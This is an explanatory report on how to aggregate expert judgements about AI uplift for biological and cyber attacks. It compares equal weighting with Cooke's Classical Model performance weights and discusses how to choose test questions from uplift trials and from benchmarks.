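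When everyone moves towards the average, individuals become more accurate, but the group's answer is as wrong as before. The range of estimates also halves and no longer includes the truth. If the expert who said 80% dominates the discussion, the range narrows by the same amount and the group's answer gets worse. Collecting estimates privately gives some protection, but a persuasive speaker can still change what people privately believe. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, so confidence doesn't show who deserves more influence.

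Shared information can have the same effect even when nobody dominates the discussion. Suppose five of nine experts have read the same company report, which exaggerates what criminals do with AI, and they tell the other four about it. All nine estimates now depend on that report. The experts agree more closely, but the panel has no more evidence than before. The only member who has investigated ransomware gangs may say little, because nobody else knows enough to ask about those investigations.

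On the fourth hacking exercise in SaferAI's earlier pilot, the first of two groups started at 40%, 55% and 60%, and its average rose from 52% to 58% after discussion. The second group started at 32% and 35%, and its average barely changed. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If the true chance was below 55%, the first group's average moved away from it. If it was higher, the second group was far too low and discussion didn't correct it. With only one group, the researchers would have seen close agreement and had no sign that other experts could agree just as closely on a very different number.

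### The practical case for equal weights

An organiser can apply equal weights without knowing anyone's record, and a reader can check the calculation. The organiser also doesn't need test questions, which are hard to find for AI uplift.

Scoring may also discourage experts from taking part. An expert with a reputation to protect might refuse a test that could give their estimates a weight of zero, and SaferAI had already failed to recruit 34 of the 43 people it approached. The extra work is a weaker objection, because ten test questions with three quantiles each would add only 30 numbers to a task that already required about 200 per round.

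Equal weights also give critics less to dispute. Suppose a government restricts an AI model because of a panel's estimate. If the panel used performance weights, the developer can object to the test questions, the scoring rule and the cutoff, and an expert who got zero weight may object too. Equal weights remove these objections. The developer can still object to the choice of experts, which can change the estimate. In the pilot, three of the five final answers on the fourth exercise came from the group with higher estimates, and the overall average was 48%. With two experts from that group and three from the other, it would have been about 43%.

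Organisers can also end up judging performance without saying so. In the pilot, SaferAI discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, which gave those experts a weight of zero. This was reasonable, but SaferAI decided it after seeing the answers, and a rule published in advance would have been easier to defend.

The developers of the IDEA protocol don't insist on equal weights either. They tested it in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Hemming and colleagues say that past performance on similar questions could identify the most valuable experts. Equal weights are easiest to defend when organisers have no similar questions on which to judge the experts.

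### Signs of a badly run panel

With equal weights, a careless answer counts as much as a careful one, so the quality of the result depends heavily on how the organisers run the panel. *Delphi Critique*, an attack on how researchers used the Delphi method, criticises vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues, unsystematic selection of experts and group pressure mistaken for consensus. It also found that laypeople and experts mostly gave indistinguishable results. The superforecasters and experts in the 2025 biorisk survey gave similar numbers too, which could mean that both groups were right or that expertise didn't help much.

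Time pressure is easy to check. In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues gave the experts seven and a half minutes to study each exercise and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. They acknowledge that this was short, and the later ransomware panel had far longer. Other warning signs are:

- The organisers don't say how many people they invited or how they chose them.
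- They publish only the final answers, so readers can't see how much the discussion changed them.
- Experts see each other's numbers before giving their own, or the facilitator pushes them to agree.
- The written reasons show that experts were answering different questions.
- Someone gives a value with AI below the baseline, or the same value for every level of capability, and nobody asks why.
- Experts drop out between rounds and the organisers don't report their first answers. If the people who leave are the ones who disagreed with the group, the range will narrow even if nobody has changed their mind.

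## Calculating performance weights from test questions

In the Classical Model, each expert answers perhaps ten test questions, in the same format as the target questions, and gets one score for calibration and one for information. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight.

### The calibration score

For each question, an expert states her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her stated probabilities are right, the true answer has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, a 45% chance for each of the two middle bins and a 5% chance for the highest. Over ten questions, she should expect 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true answers in the four bins. The organisers count the actual numbers and calculate how far they are from the expected ones:

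> G = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ 0.05)]

N is the number of test questions, s₁ is the share of true answers that fall in the lowest bin, s₂ is the share in the next bin, and so on. "ln" is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing to G. G is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities, and it grows as they differ more.

A large G could still be bad luck, so the organisers convert it into a probability:

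> calibration score = the probability of a G at least this large if the expert's stated probabilities are right

This is the p-value of a statistical test. The organisers get it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how much G varies by chance. The approximation requires the test questions to be independent, but Calleo (2026) warns in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that they often aren't.

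The score has some odd features. Ten answers can't split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so the best possible split is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which scores 0.83. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true answers, five on each side of her medians, scores only 0.55, because 90% ranges that never miss may be too wide. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same answers except for four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because a true answer equal to the median counts as falling below it, which changes the split from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 1, 6, 2, 1.

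Cooke's test uses only which bin the true answer falls in, so a range that narrowly misses the answer lowers the score as much as one that misses it by a factor of a thousand. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tried four other tests that also use the answer's position within the bin. Of 530 experts in past studies, 27% scored above 0.05 on Cooke's test and 62% did on the most lenient alternative, which is less sensitive to overconfidence. But the alternatives need a complete distribution for each expert, so the analyst has to fill in the parts that the expert never stated.

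### The information score

To calculate the information score, the organisers first fix a range for each question. They take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if they know it, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If the answer is a percentage, they can simply use 0 to 100. They then spread the probability in each bin evenly across that bin and compare the result with a flat distribution over the whole range:

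> information score for one question = 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the range that the four bins cover, from lowest to highest. An expert whose bins cover 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the range has given no information and scores zero. An expert's overall score is the average over all the test questions. Hanea and Nane advise using a logarithmic scale when the experts' answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude.

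For a percentage, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Halving the width of the range, to quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, raises the score to 1.15. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although their range is three times as wide as the second one, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

Anyone can get a high information score by giving narrow ranges, because the formula doesn't account for whether the answers are right. The score also depends on the other experts, since one expert's extreme answer widens the overall range of answers and raises everyone else's score.

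### Three experts and ten test questions

The organisers multiply the two scores and apply a cut-off:

> unscaled weight = calibration score × information score, or 0 if the calibration score is below the cut-off

They then divide each expert's result by the panel's total, so the weights add up to 100%. In the following example, the information scores are assumed and the cut-off is low enough to include everyone.

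| Expert | True answers in the four bins | G | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 64% |
| B | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 36% |

B is the most precise expert but gets almost no weight. B gives very narrow ranges, and the true answer falls outside them seven times out of ten. B's information score is 2.5 times A's, but B's calibration score is about 8,400 times lower. To get as much weight as A, B would need an information score of about 6,700. Each halving of the ranges adds only about 0.6 to that score, so B would have to halve them more than 10,000 times. The highest information score among the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane collected was 3.81.

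Cooke designed the model so that an expert can't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, calls calibration a "fast" function and information a "slow" one. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Information therefore matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

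The split between A and C is much less secure. Their results differ by a single answer, which fell in C's lowest bin and A's third bin. If it had fallen in C's third bin too, C would have had 60% of the weight instead of 36%.

### Pooling the answers and setting the cut-off

The organisers combine the experts' distributions by averaging their probabilities:

> pool's probability of an outcome = the sum over all experts of weight × that expert's probability of the outcome

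Averaging the experts' distributions is different from averaging their quantiles. Suppose that on one question A's quantiles are 5%, 15% and 25%, and C's are 40%, 50% and 60%. With 64% of the weight on A and 36% on C, the pool's quantiles are about 5.5%, 21% and 59%, whereas the weighted average of the two medians is 28%. The pool's range covers almost all of both experts' ranges, so its information score is only 0.45, although both experts score above 1.1 on this question.

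Since the pool has quantiles for every test question, the organisers can score it as if it were another expert. They often use this score to choose the cut-off, an idea that Cooke credits to the statistician Simon French in *Response to discussants* (2008). They start with everyone in the pool, drop the expert with the worst calibration score, recalculate the weights and score the new pool. They repeat this until one expert is left, then keep the pool with the highest product of calibration and information scores.

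This procedure often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In the example, A alone scores 0.66. A pool of A and C can't be more informative than the weighted average of its members, which is 0.94, so it would need a calibration score above 0.70 to beat A. With ten questions, only splits of 1, 4, 4, 1; 1, 5, 3, 1; or 1, 3, 5, 1 score that high. With any other split, C gets no weight, even though C is reasonably well calibrated and more informative than A.

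*Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores of 11 experts on up to 15 test questions about local fish, from a study of whether Asian carp could establish themselves in Lake Erie. The two most informative experts had calibration scores of 0.006 and 0.000002 and would have had almost no weight under any cut-off. The best calibrated expert would have had 19% of the weight with no cut-off, but had all of it with the optimised cut-off. Two other experts had a higher product of calibration and information, but the procedure could never have chosen either of them alone, because it drops the worst calibrated experts first.

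*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) says that experts without weight are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures what they know. They also help to set the range for each question, and the organisers keep their written reasons. The carp study supports this only in part. Removing any one of the ten unweighted experts left the result unchanged, as expected when the eleventh had all the weight. The result depended a good deal on that eleventh expert, whose removal changed it by 1.87 on the information scale. For comparison, the individual experts differed from the equal-weight pool by between 0.6 and 3.4 on the same scale.

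Organisers can instead fix the cut-off at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01. A cut-off of 0.05 would have kept nine of the carp experts, none with more than about 20% of the weight. Organisers can also set the cut-off so low that every expert gets some weight, as the volcanologist Willy Aspinall prefers. Cooke says this doesn't really fit the theory behind the weights but has worked well in practice. As with SaferAI's exclusion of two experts, the choice is easier to defend if the organisers announce it in advance.

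### Global and item weights

The weights so far are global, meaning that an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights vary from question to question. They use the same calibration score, but replace the average information score with the score for the question at hand:

> unscaled item weight = calibration score × information score on this question, or 0 if the calibration score is below the cut-off

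The organisers can calculate this for target questions too, because the information score doesn't require the true answer. If A knows little about one target question and gives a wide range that scores 0.2 for information, while C scores 1.8, C's weight on that question rises from 36% to 77%.

Item weights let experts reduce their own influence on matters they know little about. A virologist could give narrow ranges for laboratory success and wide ones for the number of people who want to start an epidemic. This works only if experts can tell when they know less, and Cooke cites anecdotal evidence that they get better at it with training. Hanea and Nane compared item weights with global weights in 74 past studies. Item weights gave a more informative pool in 57% of the studies, a better calibrated one in 21% and a higher product of the two scores in 41%.

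### Whether the weights reward honest answers

Organisers could ignore the individual scores and search for whatever weights give the best combined estimate. Cooke argues against this because the resulting weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did, and because experts might change their answers to influence the result. He wants a rule under which experts do best by saying what they think.

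A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and receives a penalty of twice the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Her expected penalty is 0.42 if she says 30% and 0.60 if she says 0%. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, she would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, so she would get a better expected score by misreporting her belief.

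Cooke's weights are strictly proper only asymptotically, as the number of independent test questions grows without limit, and only with a cut-off above zero. The theory doesn't determine how far above zero the cut-off should be. With enough questions, an expert who shifts or narrows all her ranges should expect to fall below any such cut-off and get no weight, however informative they look.

With ten questions, an expert can slightly raise her expected score by overstating her confidence. Suppose her beliefs follow bell curves and her honest information score would be 0.8. If she reports her 8% and 92% quantiles as her 5% and 95% quantiles, her expected calibration score falls by about a tenth, but her information score rises by about a sixth. The expected product of the two scores is about 6% higher than if she had been honest, though few experts would work this out.

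Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest about each variable. The calibration score doesn't, because it depends only on how many true values fall in each of the four bins. An expert could give very wide ranges on nine questions and an extremely narrow one on the tenth. She would probably miss once in ten, as an honest expert would expect to. Making the tenth range a thousand times narrower would raise her average information score by about as much as halving all ten ranges. Organisers would notice this trick if they looked at her individual answers, but not from her calibration score.

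### Whether a p-value measures merit

The Classical Model gives an expert with a p-value of 0.8 twice the weight of an equally informative expert with a p-value of 0.4. Researchers normally use p-values to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, not to measure how much better one hypothesis is than another. Hanea and Nane warn against treating differences between experts who both score well as very meaningful, but Calleo points out that the weights and the optimised cut-off depend on the exact scores, not just on their ranking.

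Luck alone can produce large differences in experts' scores. If two experts' stated probabilities are exactly right and each answers ten independent questions, one will score at least twice as high as the other about 40% of the time.

A p-value also depends on the number of test questions. If the organisers asked 40 questions and the answers fell in the same proportions as before, A's calibration score would drop from 0.83 to 0.31 and C's from 0.31 to 0.003. C's weight would fall from 36% to about 1%. A's ranges would still miss 20% of the time and C's 30%, a difference that hardly justifies giving A 80 times as much weight. Because of this effect, the carp study scored everyone as if they had answered 11 questions, the number that one expert had completed. Organisers can make the same adjustment in the software to even out the weights, but Hanea and Nane recommend it only for comparing studies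 of different sizes.

Cooke replies that he uses the p-value to measure how well the data support the claim that an expert's probabilities are accurate, not to reject hypotheses. He accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but says that most panels contain such differences. The carp panel's calibration scores, for example, ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76.

That answer is convincing for B, who would get almost no weight under any reasonable measure of calibration, but less so for A and C, whose weights depend on one test answer. The chi-square approximation is poor for ten questions, but its error matters less than luck. Exact calculations give A, B and C calibration scores of 1, 0.00003 and 0.36, which change their weights only to 65%, 0.005% and 35%.

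### Brier, logarithmic and quantile scores

Forecasting tournaments usually score each forecast separately and average the results. The Brier score is the squared penalty from the rain example, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Unlike Cooke's weights, both are strictly proper for any number of questions.

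Cooke objects that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compare two forecasters who each give 1,000 daily forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days at every level below 50% and on 99% of the days at every level above. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better scores:

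| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.50 | −0.32 |

Whether this is a flaw in the scores, as Nane and Cooke treat it, depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be wrong on 250 days with the first forecaster and on only ten with the second. But the first is better for anyone who needs the probability itself, because the second says 45% when the chance is 1%. Users of a panel on AI uplift need the probability itself. A government that is told 1.5% needs to know whether the risk is nearer to 1.5% or 0.05%, and a forecaster who only ranks the dangers correctly can't tell it.

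Quantile scores do a similar job for quantities. The interval score, which combines the quantile scores for the two ends of a range, works like this for a 90% range:

> interval score = width of the range + 20 × the distance by which the true answer falls outside it

Lower scores are better. The taxi driver who gave a range of 25 to 60 minutes would score 35 if the drive took 50 minutes, 115 if it took 64 and 835 if it took 100. Unlike Cooke's calibration score, this score reflects how far the answer fell outside her range. But it is in minutes, so organisers would need to put it on a common scale before adding it to a score in deaths or dollars. Cooke's two scores have no units, so organisers can use them to combine results from questions about quite different things.

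None of Cooke's scores directly rewards a median close to the truth. In data on 526 experts, Nane and Cooke found only a weak link between good calibration and small percentage errors in the medians. An organiser who wants a single best estimate may therefore prefer a different weighting rule from an organiser who wants a trustworthy range.

The form of the test questions may determine which scoring method to use. The standard Classical Model scores estimates of quantities, not of yes-or-no events. Hanea and Nane mention a version for events, but it needs many more test questions and has rarely been used. If organisers can find only yes-or-no questions, such as "Will a model pass this test by June?", the Brier and logarithmic scores are more practical.

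## Choosing test questions for AI uplift

A good test question for AI uplift is close to the target, meaning that the knowledge an expert needs to answer it would also help her estimate the risk of an attack. Its answer is secret, because an expert who already knows the answer shows only that she reads the news. It is also independent of the other test questions, so that one surprise doesn't make her wrong on all of them at once. Organisers have four main places to look:

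| Source | Closeness to the target | Secrecy of the answer | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of uplift trials | High for attackers' skill, low for everything else | Good until publication | Poor within a trial, better between trials |
| Dates when AI passes benchmarks | Moderate, because they show what a model knows and not what people do with it | Good for tests that AI hasn't passed yet | Poor, because most depend on the overall speed of AI progress |
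| Counts of attacks and other incidents | High for the number of attempts, low for AI's effect on it | Good for future years, poor for past ones | Poor between regions and neighbouring years |
| Details of past attacks | Moderate for motives and obstacles, very low for AI | Poor for famous cases | Fairly good between unrelated cases |

Questions about incident counts and past attacks relate to how many people will attempt an attack, which no trial can measure. But to predict next year's terrorist attacks in a region, an expert mostly needs to know about local conflicts and conventional weapons. Questions about past bioweapons plots are more relevant, but there have been few plots and specialists know the famous ones. An organiser could ask about obscure details, such as how much money a group spent, though a good answer might show only that the expert has read the court files.

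Trials and benchmarks at least involve AI, and experts have already made forecasts about both.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked on laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was whether a novice completed all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did.

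Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a study in which some novices used AI, before the results were in. These were close to ideal conditions for testing forecasters. The scientists who judged the novices' work didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't have leaked the results. The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak in the same survey, so the accuracy of their predictions can be compared with their risk estimates.

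| Median forecast | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Almost everyone's estimates were too high, including those of Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial and had assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they calculated how many participants they needed.

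The evidence for a difference between the groups is too weak to conclude that superforecasters deserve more weight than virologists. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got p-values of 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. For superforecasters against the two expert groups combined, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that another set of virologists would have done better.

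### Success rates and uplift give different winners

The forecast success rates were too high by more than bad luck in the laboratory can explain. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the median superforecaster predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 novices would have been about 0.3%. If it had been 27%, the overall median forecast, the chance would have been about one in a million.

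The ratio is much less certain. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which contains the ratios of all the medians in the table. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. The researchers would have needed more than 400 novices in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

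Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial after the fact, because more people had succeeded at the individual tasks than at the whole sequence. They estimated that AI increased success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If that estimate is about right, the virologists came closest on uplift, even though they were furthest off on the success rates. Most of their error came from overestimating novices' ability. They expected 30% to succeed without AI, four and a half times the actual rate, but expected AI to raise that rate by only a third.

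Scoring the success rates will therefore favour the superforecasters, while scoring the ratio will favour the virologists, if anyone. The ratio is closer to what the panel has to estimate, but the trial was too small to show who was right about it, and the ratios here are only ratios of medians.

### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues scored each forecaster on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards accurate and informative quantiles. The top fifth were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. After learning the trial's results, the top scorers lowered their median to 0.10%, and the median for the whole group fell to 0.2%.

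Giving all the weight to the top scorers would therefore have lowered the first estimate by less than half, and even that reduction may be due to chance. The middle half of the top scorers' estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range, and 15 forecasters picked at random could easily have had a median as low as 0.18%. Defining the top scorers as the top fifth was also arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, although they tried other thresholds.

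People who agree about laboratory results can apparently still disagree greatly about the risk of outbreaks. The forecasters' hypothetical answers fit this. Most thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly related to the ability to make an influenza virus. But when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 50% of novices succeeded instead of 5%, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%.

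A trial of novices may also test the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the trial, argues that help for experts matters more. Righetti's baseline supports this, because biology PhDs account for about three quarters of its risk. A forecaster who knows exactly how undergraduates will do in a laboratory may know little about how much AI helps a trained virologist.

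The case for using trials is stronger when the target is another trial. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasts came from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict the results of studies before they are published. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and weighting forecasters depends on this consistency. Expertise in the field didn't increase accuracy, so an organiser couldn't have identified the best forecasters from their job titles.

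DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, as they did with Active Site, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects were large. More confident forecasters were less accurate. This is a bad sign for item weights, which depend on experts knowing when they know less, though the pattern between forecasters may not hold across one person's answers. In a smaller study, *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were also far too optimistic about a trial that found no effect, and those who called themselves experts were especially slow to accept new information that the treatment didn't work.

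### Benchmarks and computer-based tasks

On benchmarks, however, experts underestimated AI progress. Most of the 2025 biorisk panel did not expect AI to match top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably also reached another of the panel's 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

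Novices in the Active Site trial could also use o3, the model that matched top virologists on a written test, but it gave them no clear advantage in completing the laboratory work. An expert who expected little from AI would have done badly on a question about the written test and well on one about the laboratory work.

Questions that ask for dates also favour experts who expected fast progress, if they are scored early. Suppose an organiser asks when AI will reach each of 13 capabilities, and scores the panel a year later. Only the capabilities that AI has already reached will have known dates, so an expert who correctly said that the others would take longer gets no credit for it. It is better to ask for the probability that AI will pass each test by a fixed date, because every question can then be scored on that date, whether or not AI has passed.

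Trials run entirely on a computer can also favor experts who expect large uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. The models, which included o3, were mostly of the same generation as Active Site's. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the sets without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three.

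The study was small and less strict than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background did most of the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had a science background, typically did one coding task each. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the paper, notes that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. The AI models often did better alone than novices did with AI, so a question about the models' own scores would have had yet another answer.

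A forecast that AI would double novices' success would have been much too high for Active Site's main result and much too low for this one. The two trials differ in many ways, but both would count as "AI uplift for novices in biology" on a list of possible test questions.

### Who earns weight depends on the mix

Imagine two experts. One expects a lot from AI. Her forecasts of benchmark dates are well calibrated, but every laboratory result falls below her 5% quantile. The other expects little, so her laboratory forecasts are well calibrated, but AI passes every benchmark before her 5% quantile. If an organiser scores them on ten questions with Cooke's calibration score, the result depends almost entirely on how many questions of each type there are:

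| Test questions | Expert who expects a lot | Expert who expects little |
|---|---|---|
| 8 laboratory, 2 benchmark | 0.00000002 | 0.30 |
| 5 laboratory, 5 benchmark | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 laboratory, 8 benchmark | 0.30 | 0.00000002 |

The expert who expects little uplift gets practically all the weight with eight laboratory questions and practically none with eight benchmark questions. With an even mix, both experts get the same very low score, and a cut-off of 0.01 would exclude them.

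Real experts are less extreme, and many seem to have made both mistakes. The 2025 panel expected AI to pass benchmarks later than it did, and a later panel of similar people overestimated laboratory success. Experts would do best on a mixed test if they thought that AI will pass written tests quickly but that passing them means little in a laboratory, at least at first. A test made up only of benchmark dates couldn't distinguish this coherent view from general enthusiasm about AI.

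Any mix of test questions favours some experts over others, but organisers can base the mix on what the panel has to estimate. Benchmark questions are more relevant if the panel is estimating what models will be able to do in 2028, while questions about trials are more relevant if it is estimating how many people could make a virus with a given model. A panel that estimates each step of an attack separately could weight experts differently for different steps, but few steps have enough test questions to support this. Organisers should fix the mix before they see the experts' answers, because afterwards they could pick one that gives almost any expert the top score.

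### How test questions age

A trial shows how well experts understood the AI models of the time. Companies released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, according to a study co-author writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Some people explained the trial's result by saying that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Two forecasters could have predicted a 5% success rate for these different reasons and received the same score, even though they would expect different results with better models.

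Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found evidence for the second explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They read the novices' notebooks and conversations with AI for one core task, which began with choosing materials and a method on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had ordered several kinds, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

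This changes the success rate for the hands-on part of the task from 21% to 41%. If better advice had led all 60 people to start that part with the right materials and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 novices with AI (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and handle badly written questions better.

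The debate about tacit knowledge is unresolved. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, and that only expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure nobody has documented, takes years. They also work for SecureBio, and Mak co-wrote the reanalysis, so the two opinions are not independent. The trial's results give each side some support. Novices did better than the researchers expected at growing cells, a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, but people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

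An organiser may keep giving a high weight to a forecaster who was right in 2025 for a temporary reason, even after that reason has gone. After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 had moved to between 6% and 7.5%, very close to the 2025 result. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis came out. If a repeat with newer models finds a success rate of 20%, the 2025 scores will have been a poor guide to who understood AI in 2026.

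It would help to ask about each part of a task separately. For example, asking how many novices would choose the right materials, and how many of those would then succeed, would have separated forecasters who doubted the models from those who doubted the novices. Organisers should also give recent questions more weight, or at least check whether experts who did well on old questions still do well on new ones.

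Results also stay secret for only a limited time. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, so a new panel can't be tested on them. The trial had ended in August 2025, which gave organisers about six months to ask people to predict the results. Organisers can arrange this with the researchers in advance, as Active Site did.

### Newer trials

Few other large trials are available. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned one on cyberattacks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill tried three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage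 points for novices and by 5 points for participants with technical training.

The researchers published this in May 2026, four months after the trial ended, so there was again time to collect forecasts. The results would make good test questions for a panel on ransomware or data theft. They are less relevant to a question about epidemics, but they might still show which experts have a realistic idea of how people use AI on tasks beyond their skills. The novices gained most on the first questions in each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them get started and keep going more than it helped them finish. Similarly, Active Site's novices got further through the steps with AI but did not complete the whole sequence more often.

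The UK institute's laboratory studies were more worrying than Active Site's. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. If a panel had forecast the results of these studies instead of Active Site's, different experts might have received the highest weights.

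The co-author writing for METR wants researchers to run such trials about every six months, and says the main obstacle is finding skilled staff. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of creating a leading biology benchmark. Even at two trials a year, an organiser who wanted one question from each of ten trials would need five years to collect them, and the oldest would be about models no longer in use.

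### Why related questions count as fewer

Scoring forecasters on many questions about one trial is a shortcut that can count a single mistake many times. Parry and colleagues asked 12 questions about one trial, so all of them involved the same novices, laboratory and AI models. A forecaster who overestimated the novices' ability would probably have been too high on most of the questions.

In October 2026, Calleo measured how much related test questions can distort Cooke's calibration score. One of the panels he studied had 21 test questions on political violence, and eight of them asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. Suppose an expert's ranges are right, but terrorism surges worldwide that year. The true answers may then exceed her 95% quantile in five regions at once. The score is calculated as if the regions were unrelated, in which case this would almost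 never happen to a well-calibrated expert, so she scores very low. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

He measures the problem with an effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. He estimated it for three panels:

| Subject | Test questions | Effective number |
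|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 |

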